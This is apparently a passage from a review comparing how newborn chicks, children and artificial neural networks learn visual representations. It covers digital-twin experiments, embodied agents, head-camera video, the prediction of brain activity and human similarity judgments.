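The classifier had an advantage over the chicks because it learned from labelled pictures of both objects, taken from nearly every angle. Each chick had seen only one object, from one range of angles, and had no labels. Pandey and colleagues respond that the classifier only measures information the network already contains. They also made the test harder by training the classifier on one viewpoint range and testing it on the other 11. Scores fell but stayed well above chance.

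Another of their experiments suggests that the labels matter a lot. They trained the same kinds of network on video from cameras that adults wore during daily activities. This video is very unlikely to have shown either of the chicks' objects. Seven of the 11 networks did better after this training than after training in the virtual chamber, two did worse, and two showed no difference. A network can therefore do well on this test without having seen the object that the chick grew up with. It needs general features that change little with viewpoint, and the classifier can learn the rest from the labelled pictures.

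The researchers also devised a test without labels. They attached a decoder to each network and trained it to reconstruct images of a single object seen from a single range of angles. If the network recognises that object from new angles, the decoder should reconstruct it more accurately than an unfamiliar object. This happened with the convolutional network and three of four transformers, but the reported statistics imply average differences of only about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. This test is a much fairer comparison with the chicks, and its result is much weaker than the classifier scores suggest.

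A third comparison is whether the same viewpoints are difficult for chicks and networks. Different chicks tended to have trouble with the same viewpoints (the reliability of their average pattern was 0.84), and nearly all the networks with a time-based objective correlated with that pattern at least as well as a typical chick did. But there were only 12 viewpoint ranges, and some may be hard for almost any visual system because the two objects look alike from those angles.

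Wood and his colleagues have revised his original conclusion. They now argue that the newborn brain has an innate, general ability to learn from changes over time, and that this is enough for learning to recognise objects in the chamber. The digital twins undermine the argument that the chamber offered too little to learn from, but they can't show that the chicks learned this way. The researchers acknowledge that chicks and networks may rely on different features, including parts smaller than the whole object.

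### Line drawings

A failure shared by an animal and a model can be more informative than a shared success, since many kinds of learner can master an easy task. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* uses earlier experiments in which chicks raised with normal objects learned to recognise them, while chicks raised with line drawings did not. Transformers with a time-based objective showed the same pattern in digital twins of these experiments. Convolutional networks with the same objective also learned from the line drawings.

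The convolutional networks' built-in assumptions about images let them learn from visual experience that was inadequate for a chick, so a higher score made them a worse model of the animal. One contrast between two conditions is limited evidence, but it holds the experience and the objective fixed while the architecture changes.

Pandey and colleagues also speculate that retinal waves turn a general learner into something like a convolutional network before birth. If that had happened in the chicks, they might have been expected to learn from line drawings too. Perhaps the waves produce only some of a convolutional network's structure, or the chicks failed for a reason unrelated to architecture, such as paying less attention to a drawing.

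### From colour to shape

*Computational origins of shape perception* tests whether models group new objects by shape, which is a different ability from recognising a familiar object from a new angle. It uses a virtual copy of a chamber in which the only object had two faces, each with its own colour and shape. Training on this one object shifted all but the smallest transformer from grouping new objects by colour to grouping them by shape.

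The researchers then changed the agent's experience one part at a time. Shuffling the frames prevented the shift to shape. The shift was mostly weak or incomplete when the agent kept its head still or jumped between places instead of walking. In repeated runs with one size of transformer, nine of ten networks learned to group by shape when the agent explored freely, compared with four of ten when it could only jump from side to side. Convolutional networks learned to group by shape in every condition except the shuffled one. They needed less varied experience because their architecture supplied some of what the transformers had to learn.

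These experiments also show how much the digital twins depend on the virtual agent. Its programmers made it keep looking at the object while it walked and then turn its head in every direction. The network benefited from the resulting views without having to learn this behaviour.

The shift to shape also depended heavily on how the researchers chose to alter the images. Transformers trained on unaltered head-camera video from adults still grouped by colour. Blurring, cropping and flipping made no difference, but random colour changes or conversion to grey produced grouping by shape. An objective that requires the same code for a red and a grey version of a view encourages the network to ignore colour.

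The researchers looked in the eye for a natural substitute for the image distortions. Human colour vision is best in a small central region, so they built an artificial retina that showed colour only there. With a region of roughly human size, all but the smallest transformer learned to group by shape without any other distortions. They didn't with larger regions, although a more realistic artificial retina did produce shape grouping with a larger region. This explanation fits people better than it fits chicks, because a chicken's retina has more cones, the cells used for colour vision, than rods.

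### Agents that have to act

A classifier test measures whether a network contains enough information for someone with labelled examples to identify the object. A chick has to use that information itself, and so did the 312 artificial agents in Pak and colleagues' study. The agents moved around virtual chambers and learned from the images their own cameras captured.

Each agent had a visual network with two convolutional layers and a second network that chose whether to move or turn. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to increase a reward. Each of three algorithms rewarded an agent for seeing something new or hard to predict, and there was no outside reward. After a million steps, the researchers fixed the agents' weights and gave the agents the chicks' tests, measuring preference by the time spent near each screen.

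| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object when the other screen was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object across new views | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents reliably preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like the familiar image in most trials. Pak and colleagues call this view-dependent recognition. Nearly three quarters of the agents showed no reliable preference. If the criterion was the usual 5% significance level, a few of the successful agents may have passed by chance.

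*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* reports an even clearer difference. Chicks raised with one object in front of one background all recognised it in front of new backgrounds. None of the artificial chicks did, whichever learning algorithm they used, because they had learned the object and its background together.

These agents failed in chambers where other networks had apparently succeeded. Pak and colleagues suspect the parts that handle memory and decisions rather than the visual network, because convolutional networks had already learned suitable features in the same surroundings. But even the smallest convolutional network in the later digital-twin study had four layers, and its only task was to learn features.

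Motivation is another possible cause. An imprinted chick seeks out what it knows, but these agents were rewarded for novelty, so they had little reason to choose the familiar object over a new one, even if they could tell them apart. Some agents did stay near the object, perhaps because it was the most interesting thing to look at in a bare white room. The experiment shows that these agents don't behave like chicks, but it can't show whether they failed to recognise the object or weren't motivated to approach it. Applying the labelled classifier to the agents' own visual networks would help to separate the two explanations.

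A chick and an agent can also have different experiences in the same room. An agent that spends its early training facing a wall sees little of the object, and its later behaviour depends on what it saw. This may partly explain why agents with the same architecture behaved so differently from one another, while the chicks mostly behaved alike. The way a moving learner explores is one of the biases that determine what it sees.

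### Video from children's head cameras

A camera on a child's head can record part of what the child sees. In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained self-supervised networks on about 200 hours of such video, recorded by one child over two years. The best of these networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet across a range of visual tests. Video from two other children gave similar results.

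Yuan's *Beyond learnability* says this shows that children could plausibly acquire sophisticated visual representations from natural input without inherent biases. That is too strong if it means no biases at all, because the networks still had an architecture and an objective, and some of the objectives required different crops of one image to have similar codes. A more defensible claim is that a learner doesn't need built-in knowledge of objects to reach this level. As with the digital twins, the tests also relied on labelled examples that the child never received.

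Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by using what people said to the child as labels. They trained a network on 61 hours of one child's video and a transcript of that speech, teaching it to match each utterance with the images recorded at the same time. They then gave it a word and four images from the child's world, and it picked the right image 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 66.7% on the same test.

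The network did much worse on pictures of objects from outside the child's world, shown on plain backgrounds. It scored 34.7%, where guessing would again score 25%. It had learned to connect "ball" with the kind of scene in which this child saw balls, and only partly with balls in general. A toddler's shape bias would help with unfamiliar examples. But the network learned from perhaps 1% of the child's waking hours, so its narrow concepts could come from too little experience as well as from the wrong biases.

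Larger collections can help separate these explanations. BabyView, a 493-hour video collection that Bria Long and colleagues introduced in 2024, has sharper images than earlier recordings and a taller field of view, which shows more of what children hold. Networks trained on it improved with more hours of video but still performed worse than networks trained on curated collections, particularly in vision. The earlier results with infant-like vision and naturally ordered frames suggest that the way a network uses the video also matters.

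None of these amounts comes close to a childhood, since even 493 hours is only about seven weeks of waking life. A network that falls short of a two-year-old after this training may have poorer biases, less experience or both, so using real video does not remove the confound. The recordings also show where the child's head was pointing, but not exactly where the child was looking or what the child felt while handling things. The child chose what to pick up and turn over, perhaps because it was puzzling, but the network cannot choose its next input.

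## Architecture, training data and the prediction of brain activity

Researchers can train a network again with a different architecture or different images, but they can't repeat a child's development with a different visual system. If one version of the network predicts brain activity better than the other, the difference between them should explain why. These studies use encoding models and RSA, with recordings from people viewing photographs in a scanner or from monkeys with electrodes in their visual cortex.

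Studies that use neural networks to predict brain activity seem to contradict each other. In some, trained networks of very different design predict brain activity about equally well, which suggests that architecture hardly matters. Others suggest that training hardly matters, because convolutional networks predict it well even with random weights.

### Changing one thing at a time

Ready-made networks tend to differ in several ways at once, as discussed earlier. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) avoided this problem in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* by training over 600 networks themselves and varying size and training data separately.

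Even a clean contrast holds only for the chosen setting of everything else. Consider some made-up encoding scores:

| | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Here the convolutional network scores 0.20 higher than the transformer before training, but the two score the same afterwards, because training raises the convolutional network's score by 0.15 and the transformer's by 0.35. A study's conclusion about whether architecture matters would therefore depend on whether it tested the networks before or after training.

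Changing one factor can also change another by accident. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes two convolutional architectures, each trained on four collections of images. The versions trained on ImageNet, with about a million photographs, predicted neural responses better than those trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images or CLIP's 400 million captioned images. So more images don't always improve predictions. But CLIP learns to match images with captions, so its training objective differed as well as its training images.

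### Training a transformer from scratch

The most carefully controlled evidence about training comes from a study of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of the model from scratch, varying its size, the amount of training and the kind of image used. They compared the networks with fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset and MEG recordings from THINGS.

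Training raised the encoding score of the version with 7 billion weights, averaged over voxels, from 0.03 to 0.09. The score reached half its final value after about 2% of the training (roughly 800 million images). Raugel and colleagues also compared trained and untrained versions of seven other networks, including convolutional ones, and the trained versions consistently scored higher. The untrained networks differed more from one another than the trained ones did, as in the made-up table.

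Size mattered much less:

| Number of weights | Average encoding score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Increasing the number of weights roughly fiftyfold raised the score by 0.011, and each increase in size helped less than the one before. The benefit was mainly in higher brain areas, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex. This comparison leaves out the version with 7 billion weights, whose average of 0.09 would put it below the smallest network. Either the trend reverses at the largest size or the two averages cover different voxels.

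The networks first matched early visual areas, including V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and its neighbour V2. Prefrontal areas took much longer to reach half of their final score, and the delay correlated strongly (0.91) with an area's distance from V1. Areas the networks matched late also tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood, and to have a thicker cortex, slower activity and less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals.

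Raugel and colleagues suggest that a network's training may therefore mirror the development of the human cortex. Judging by the reported statistics, this parallel appears to rest on only about ten brain areas. The four properties also tend to change together between sensory and associative cortex, so they aren't four independent pieces of evidence. All the recordings came from adults, and O'Doherty and colleagues' scans of two-month-olds don't fit a simple progression from early areas to late ones.

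### The kind of image

To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the 300-million-weight network on 10 million images each: ordinary "human-centric" photographs for one, satellite images for another, and microscope images of cells for the third. Training improved the match to the brain in all three cases, so some useful features can be learned from images unlike those people grow up seeing. The copy trained on ordinary photographs still scored highest, both in V1 and in a prefrontal area far from it.

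The people in the scanner were looking at ordinary photographs, so a network trained on pictures of kitchens and dogs had practice with the kind of image in the test that one trained on images of cells lacked. Its advantage therefore may not show that human-like experience produces human-like vision. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave open whether the advantage comes from simple properties such as colour and texture or from what the photographs depict. Recording people's responses to satellite and cell images would help to separate these explanations.

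Other studies suggest that varied training data is important. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* compares how well networks with the same architecture predict activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Networks trained on varied objects or scenes did better than those trained only on faces. Gokce and Schrimpf found that networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, matched the brain less well than their results for ImageNet and ecoset would predict. Training on handwritten digits barely helped.

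### Networks that have learned nothing

The case for architecture comes from *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), by Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they started with untrained fully connected networks, vision transformers and convolutional networks with random weights. They added orders of magnitude more random features to each network's last layer, then fitted a linear map from that layer to brain recordings from monkeys and people.

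As they grew wider, the convolutional networks improved far more than the other two architectures, which improved a little. Some of the convolutional networks predicted activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area important for recognising objects, about as well as an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In people, the best ones came close to the trained AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70% of its performance in higher areas.

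Width helped only under certain conditions. The successful networks pooled activity over neighbouring positions while increasing the number of channels, or kinds of feature. They also needed nonlinear units, which set negative values to zero. Without these, two successive layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ do no more than a single layer could, since

$$W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)x$$

When the researchers removed the nonlinearity, widening the network stopped helping, probably because the extra features only recombined what a linear map could already use. Performance also fell when they scrambled the pixels so that each filter received scattered points instead of a connected patch.

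Calling these networks "untrained" is slightly misleading, because the linear map was trained on brain responses. The fitting might find a combination of random features that is useful by chance, but this can't fully explain the result, because transformers and fully connected networks of matched width did substantially worse. A few principal components, the main patterns of variation in the features, also retained much of the convolutional networks' predictive power. Much of that power seems to come from the assumption that nearby pixels belong together.

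A simple classifier trained on the same features was far worse than AlexNet at sorting scenes into categories. So a network can predict brain activity fairly well without features that make human categories easy to extract, which is a serious limitation for explaining human-like concepts. In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on the study, Wang and Ponce (2025) draw the modest conclusion that structure alone can help to explain the resemblance between brains and models.

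*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* uses an evolutionary search to find convolutional architectures that match brain data. With random weights, the resulting networks scored higher than trained classifiers under both regression and RSA. However, because the search selected architectures for this match, the brain data influenced their design even though it never adjusted the weights. Well-suited architectures therefore exist, but an ordinary convolutional network doesn't necessarily have one.

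### When more training stops helping

Gokce and Schrimpf asked how far training can take a network. They compared their networks with recordings from four visual areas in monkeys, V1, V2, V4 and IT, dividing each score by its noise ceiling. They also measured behaviour, by checking whether networks and primates confuse the same objects. They then fitted curves to the scores as a function of training compute, where $\tilde{C}$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, divided by $10^{13}$:

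$$S_{\text{brain}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,\tilde{C}^{-0.16}$$

$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,\tilde{C}^{-0.06}$$

Between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ operations, the brain score rises from 0.35 to 0.42 and the behavioural score from 0.19 to 0.39. With more compute, the brain score is predicted to level off at 0.48, while the behavioural score keeps growing towards a limit of 1. That limit is a long extrapolation, because by the same formula a behavioural score of 0.9 would take roughly $10^{32}$ operations, ten trillion times as many as $10^{19}$.

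The behavioural score also closely followed the networks' accuracy at naming objects. Agreement on odd-one-out choices is a different measure, and Muttenthaler and colleagues found that it had almost no relation to accuracy.

Adding training data helped more than enlarging the network. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, with ten times the compute, one should use about five times as much data and a network only twice as large. The brain score also levelled off while the behavioural score kept rising under self-supervised training with SimCLR, which uses no labels, so labels aren't the cause of this pattern.

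Architecture determined how well the networks matched the brain before training. ResNets and EfficientNets already matched it fairly well, whereas vision transformers began lower and needed more data to catch up. ConvNeXt, a newer kind of convolutional network, behaved like the transformers, so not all convolutional networks have this head start. The size of the head start is also a little uncertain, because Gokce and Schrimpf used fully trained networks to choose which layer to compare with each brain area, and a different layer might have suited the untrained ones better.

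The training objective mattered more for the architecture with weaker built-in assumptions. A small vision transformer needed far fewer training steps to reach a given brain score with self-supervised objectives than with supervised learning, while a ResNet-50 progressed similarly under every objective. A study that uses only convolutional networks may therefore easily miss differences between objectives.

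Two years later, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the work to eight datasets from monkeys and people, recorded with electrodes, fMRI, MEG and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. The scores levelled off in all eight. Widely used networks left out of the curve fitting, including versions of DINO and CLIP, followed the same trends.

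They also found two ways to raise scores above the plateau. Training a network on brain recordings alongside its usual task gave moderate gains, which carried over to other datasets and were larger when the recordings came from later visual areas. Training with one noisy EEG dataset slightly lowered the scores. Using more brain data to fit the map from network to brain had the largest effect of anything they tried.

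This second result affects how to interpret the limit of 0.48. In the 2024 study, the V1 and V2 scores came from 315 texture images, 90% of which were available for fitting the map. A network might contain the right features and still score poorly because a few hundred images are too few to find the right weights. The plateau therefore shows that further training on these tasks barely improves scores on a given test, not that the networks lack half of what the brain represents.

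### Head starts and destinations

The larger study helps explain why architecture can seem both decisive and irrelevant. Gokce and colleagues found large differences between architectures after training on few images. CORnet-S, the brain-inspired network with feedback connections, did well after minimal training, while vision transformers did worse. With more training, the gaps narrowed and transformers could overtake CORnet-S.

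A soft bias should behave this way, since enough evidence can override it. Studies of untrained networks measure how much an architecture helps predict brain activity before training, and studies of fully trained ones measure how well the networks predict it afterward, so their results can both be right.

For explaining human vision, an architecture's head start may matter more than its final score. Infants don't get the 1.7 billion curated photographs available to the larger DINOv3 networks. If two architectures reach the same score only after that much experience, their final scores are little help in deciding which is the better model of a two-year-old. But an infant's experience is continuous and partly self-chosen, so we can't place a child on these curves by counting images.

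### Early and late visual areas

Part of the disagreement arises because studies compare networks with different parts of the brain. Random convolutional filters respond to local patterns of light and dark, which is much of what early visual areas do. Later areas respond to more complex combinations, such as those that distinguish a face from a clock, and a random network is less likely to contain units that respond to these.

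Most of the evidence fits this division. Lifeboat's *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* summarises a study in which networks with random weights, if complex enough, predicted responses well in early visual cortex but not in late. Gokce and Schrimpf found that extra compute helped most in IT and least in V1. In the areas for faces, bodies and places, a trained ResNet-50 predicted activity much more accurately than one with random weights.

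Training can even make the match to V1 worse. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares a network trained to sort images into ten classes, which reached 75% accuracy, with an untrained copy that performed at chance. The untrained copy matched human V1 better under RSA. Many networks rescale their activity using averages collected during training, which an untrained network lacks, and this could have skewed the comparison. But the untrained network still matched V1 better in all five repetitions when it was given averages from real images.

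*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) reports a similar loss in a small convolutional network, under several learning rules meant to be biologically plausible. Training a network to name objects may replace general-purpose filters with ones that help with its particular categories. V1 serves many other purposes, so it is not under the same pressure to specialise.

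However, these effects are small in absolute terms. In the comparison with the ten-class network, the untrained copy's V1 score was a correlation of only 0.053. In IT, the trained and untrained networks did not differ detectably, but because the network was weak and the scores were so low, this isn't good evidence that training makes no difference in IT.

The division between early and late areas also has exceptions. V2 is an early area, but *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* reports that random weights fit its responses to texture less well than trained weights did. Kazemian and colleagues' random networks sometimes rivalled AlexNet in monkeys' IT, a late area. They did less well in people's higher visual areas, perhaps because meaning and feedback from other areas matter more there. But the human and monkey data also differ in recording method and images, so the species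 may not be the reason.

How brain-like a network is depends on the brain area and species it is compared with, and this division may not apply in mice. *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition* describes a network that predicted activity in four mouse visual areas equally well with trained and random weights. Object recognition may be the wrong training task for modelling mouse vision.

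### Features in the wrong proportions

The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of network. Suppose a network has ten binary units, one for whether something is an animal and nine for its colour. A brown dog and a white cat differ in all nine colour units, so the squared distance between them is 9. The dog and a brown truck differ only in the animal unit, so their squared distance is 1. Under basic RSA, the network's representation of the dog would therefore count as more similar to the truck's than to the cat's.

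The network still has the information needed to group the dog with the cat. If a fitted model counts the animal unit 20 times, the distances become 9 and 20, and the dog is closer to the cat. Fitting an encoding model to predict brain activity reweights units similarly.

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, measured how much this matters. They compared nine convolutional networks of 8 to 201 layers with fMRI recordings from 24 people viewing 62 images of faces, objects and places. They used RSA, first on the networks' unmodified features and then after weighting the features and layers to best match the brain data. They tested the fitted versions only on new images and new people, so the fit couldn't succeed by reproducing noise.

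Training on ImageNet increased the share of variance explained in human inferior temporal cortex (IT) by 57%, and reweighting the networks' features increased it by 124%. Networks trained to name objects thus seem to have what Storrs and colleagues call "the right features in the wrong proportions". After both training and reweighting, all nine architectures explained IT equally well.

That equality may mean that the networks learned much the same features, as Chen and Bonner (2025) argue from a much larger set of networks in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. Or it may mean that the reweighting can turn many different sets of features into a good match, which would hide real differences. Colin Conwell and colleagues, who compared 224 models in *Nature Communications* in 2024, warned that linear reweighting may be too flexible in this way.

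Without reweighting, the ranking can reverse. Storrs and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Truzzi and Cusack that used the features as they were and found that untrained networks did better than trained ones. The V1 result for the ten-class network also came from RSA. Training may add useful features while exaggerating those that matter for the network's task, and a measure without reweighting penalises the exaggeration.

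Storrs and colleagues suggest choosing the measure to suit the question. Comparing networks without fitting them is the better way to find out whether a visual diet explains how common different features are in the brain, while fitting makes more sense for finding out how complex an area's features are. The unfitted comparison seems more relevant to inductive biases. In the example with the dog and the truck, a learner that generalised a new word by its own similarities would extend the word from the dog to the truck, whatever a researcher could extract from its animal unit. An encoding model can still show whether the learner has the information needed for a more human generalisation.

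Architecture looks more important again in tests of perception. *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) measures 14 properties of biological vision in many networks, changing one factor at a time, and identifies architecture as the strongest influence. Networks with similar architectures clustered together. Two designed to resemble the brain, CORnet-RT and VOneResNet50, were close to ordinary ResNets. Clustering alone doesn't show that networks resemble humans, because related networks could share properties that human vision lacks as easily as ones it has. It is still evidence that architectures leave lasting differences that a reweighted brain score may not detect.

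### What counts as a large effect

Raugel and colleagues report statistically reliable differences between network sizes ($p < 0.001$), but these differences can be tiny. The two largest networks in that comparison scored 0.107 and 0.105. The p-value can't come from a test across the eight people in the fMRI data, because the Wilcoxon test used in the study could give a value no lower than about 0.004 even if all eight showed the same difference. The p-values presumably come from treating voxels or other measurements as separate cases, so they don't show how well the ranking would hold in new people.

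Percentages can mislead as well. An untrained network that reaches 70% of AlexNet's performance sounds close to it, while a 57% gain from training sounds large. But if the 70% refers to correlations, as encoding scores usually do, the untrained network explains only 49% as much variance, because explained variance is the square of the correlation. Training would then roughly double the variance explained:

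$$\frac{1}{0.7^2} \approx 2.04$$

By this calculation, the result that supports architecture implies a larger benefit from training than the 57% that Storrs and colleagues found. The networks, measures and images all differ, so we can't conclude that training mattered more in one study than in the other. But the two results are much less contradictory than they sound, because in both studies the untrained networks achieve a substantial share of what the trained ones do, and training adds substantially to that.

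Among trained networks, the differences between architectures are small compared with how much brain activity all of them fail to predict. A brain score of 0.48 is a little under half of the highest possible correlation, which corresponds to roughly a quarter of the variance that a perfect model could explain. Better maps from network to brain would explain some of the rest. Other training objectives might explain more, and there is already a hint of this in the networks that Mehta and Bonner trained with only a few broad labels.

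## Training objectives and human similarity judgments

The training objective seems to matter more for matching human similarity judgments than for matching brain recordings. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) compared networks on odd-one-out choices and found that the objective and the training images affected the scores, while architecture and size made almost no difference.

In their comparisons that changed only one factor, ResNet-50s trained with different objectives had quite different scores, whereas different architectures trained with the same objective scored about the same, even though some were much better at naming objects. Among self-supervised methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 did better than three methods that were more useful for classification. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 match distorted copies of an image, but unlike the other three, they also push apart the codes of different images.

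Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained on captions or on a very large labelled collection best matched human similarity judgments, most clearly after the researchers fitted a linear reweighting of each network's features to human choices. After this reweighting, these networks all scored between 60% and 61.5%, below the noise ceiling of about 67%, whether they had learned from 400 million images or 6.6 billion. Networks trained on ecoset's everyday categories did worse than those trained on ImageNet. The researchers concluded that more data was unlikely to close the gap and that networks might need another kind of supervision.

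These results concern similarities between different things, such as a cat and a candelabra. Model size does seem to matter for matching human judgments of how much a distortion has changed a picture. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that larger vision transformers, and those trained for longer, agreed less with such judgments.

### Training on a few broad classes

The standard objective for training a network on ImageNet's 1,000 categories penalises confusing a spaniel with a terrier as much as confusing a spaniel with a lorry. Mehta and Bonner tested the effect of using labels that record only broad distinctions.

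To create these labels, they passed all the ImageNet photographs through a pretrained network and applied principal component analysis to its activity. This method finds the direction along which the images differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If $x_i$ is the activity for image $i$, $\mu$ is the average activity and $v_j$ is the $j$-th direction, the image's position along that direction is

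$$z_{ij} = (x_i - \mu)^\top v_j$$

Each direction splits the images at the median. Images above it get a 1 and the rest get a 0, so $n$ directions give $2^n$ classes, and six give 64. With three directions, an image above the median on the first and third but below it on the second belongs to class 101, one of eight. When the activity came from CLIP, the first direction separated natural things from manufactured ones, and the second ran from big cats to fruit on branches.

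Mehta and Bonner then trained networks from random weights to predict these labels. An eight-class label carries at most three bits of information about an image, while a 1,000-class label carries at most about ten. Yet the eight-class networks matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network in RSA comparisons with higher visual areas in people and inferior temporal cortex in monkeys.

The eight-class networks matched human similarity judgments clearly better than the 1,000-class network did. The one with CLIP-derived labels outscored all the standard networks, including CLIP itself and DINOv3. Networks that learned broad labels from only 10,000 photographs also matched human judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer showed the same general pattern, although Mehta and Bonner trained only one network of each type per condition.

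The likely reason is that broad labels change which differences the network emphasises. Animals, food and vehicles formed distinct groups in both human judgments and the eight-class network, but blurred together in the 1,000-class network. A network that must separate 1,000 categories has to spread out the animals, and its objective does little to keep them together. But the two networks differ in more than their level of detail. When Mehta and Bonner reduced the 1,000-class network's activity to its main components, it still did not match the brain or human judgments as well as a network trained on broad labels.

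The advantage in predicting brain activity largely disappeared with encoding models, which can reweight features. With these models, networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network in predicting activity in higher visual areas, and those trained on 32 classes matched it. This fits Storrs and colleagues' finding that networks trained to name objects have useful features in the wrong proportions.

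Success on similarity judgments may also depend on how much of the score comes from separating broad categories. A model can get a high rank correlation just by separating animals from vehicles. Mehta and Bonner report that the eight-class network did better for 82% of concepts and, on average, in all ten broad categories they examined. But each concept's score covered its similarity to all the other concepts, most of which belonged to other categories. A network could therefore do well for "gorilla" by placing it far from engines and asparagus, even if it was poor at judging which animals are most like a gorilla. Comparisons restricted to animals would test that ability.

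### Where the broad distinctions come from

CLIP learned from captions, so labels derived from it might pass on much of what it learned about human concepts. The three-bit limit does not rule this out because, as Mehta and Bonner acknowledge, it restricts how much a label can reveal about one image, not how much knowledge went into choosing the classes.

One control shows that having few classes is not enough and that the choice of classes matters. The researchers applied the same splitting procedure to the raw colour values of small versions of the photographs, which produced classes based on features such as brightness and colour layout. Networks trained on these classes matched higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did.

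The researchers also created eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model drafted the classification of each ImageNet category on these distinctions, and the researchers corrected it. Models trained on the eight classes matched brain data as well as models trained on 1,000 classes did, and they matched human similarity judgments better. Models trained on labels derived from CLIP did slightly better than the eight-class models on both measures.

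Another set of labels came from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. Networks trained on these labels needed at least ten classes to outperform the 1,000-class network on similarity judgments, and at least 57 to do so on brain data. So "as few as eight" classes are not enough with every sensible set of labels.

The hand-made and WordNet labels show that the effect does not require a pretrained network, but both sets of labels contain human knowledge. People compiled WordNet, and Mehta and Bonner chose the three distinctions because they are known to organise the human visual system.

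Labels from DINOv3 answer the objection better, since its training was self-supervised. Networks trained on eight or more DINOv3-derived classes also matched human judgments better than the 1,000-class network. A learner can therefore discover useful broad distinctions from images alone, although DINOv3 needed an enormous curated collection of them.

It is unclear what would provide such a signal in an infant. Mehta and Bonner suggest that connections from the thalamus, the amygdala or the prefrontal cortex might carry coarse information about categories to the visual cortex. Their networks show that such a signal could be effective, but not that infants receive one.

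### Learning to learn new concepts

People often need to group the same things in different ways. An apple can go with red things when someone is painting, with food when they are hungry, or with whatever counts as treasure in a game. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) propose that this need shapes human representations. They tested the idea with meta-learning, in which a model is trained to learn new tasks from a few examples.

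To get enough tasks, Demircan and colleagues took 7,251 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP and turned each into a task. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes another network's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any image. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as fabric items or small animals. An image was a positive example for a task if that task's feature was active, and the strength of the activity gave a graded answer.

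In each training episode, the model received 120 images one at a time and predicted whether each was an example of a hidden concept, such as "fabric". With each new image, it also received the correct answer for the previous one. The model had to infer the concept from these answers, and the concept usually changed in the next episode.

The model took features from a pretrained image network, passed them through a linear projection and fed the result to a small transformer. Demircan and colleagues used only the projected features for the comparisons with people. Their experiment therefore tests whether meta-learning can rearrange existing features in a more human way, not whether it can produce human-like vision from scratch.

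They measured how well the features predicted human choices with McFadden's $R^2$,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{NLL}_{\text{model}}}{\text{NLL}_{\text{random}}}$$

where NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the choices people made. In an odd-one-out task, guessing gives each choice a probability of one third. A model that always gave the human choice a probability of one half would score $1 - \ln 2/\ln 3$, or about 0.37.

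Meta-learning improved predictions of people's odd-one-out choices for all four image networks tested: CLIP, SigLIP2, DINOv3 and a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing parts of images. It also improved predictions of how people learned to sort photographs by a hidden rule, such as whether an object was metallic. When people had to learn which of two objects would earn more reward, meta-learning clearly improved predictions only for DINOv3 and the masked autoencoder.

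### What the meta-learning controls show

Demircan and colleagues tested whether the gains came from learning to learn or from exposure to thousands of meaningful concepts. They trained a multitask model on the same concepts but gave it a separate output for each one, so it never had to infer which concept was relevant. This model did worse than the meta-learned model in most behavioural comparisons and in all seven of the higher visual areas they tested.

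This control may be weaker than it looks. The multitask model had a shared linear layer $V$ followed by a linear output $u_k$ for each task $k$, so its prediction depended on

$$u_k^\top(Vx) = (V^\top u_k)^\top x$$

If $V$ stretches some features and shrinks others, the outputs can compensate and keep the predictions the same. The objective therefore does little to make $V$ produce human-like similarities between images, which the odd-one-out test measures. The meta-learned model has no separate outputs that could compensate. A multitask model with a narrower or nonlinear shared layer would better test whether learning to learn is essential.

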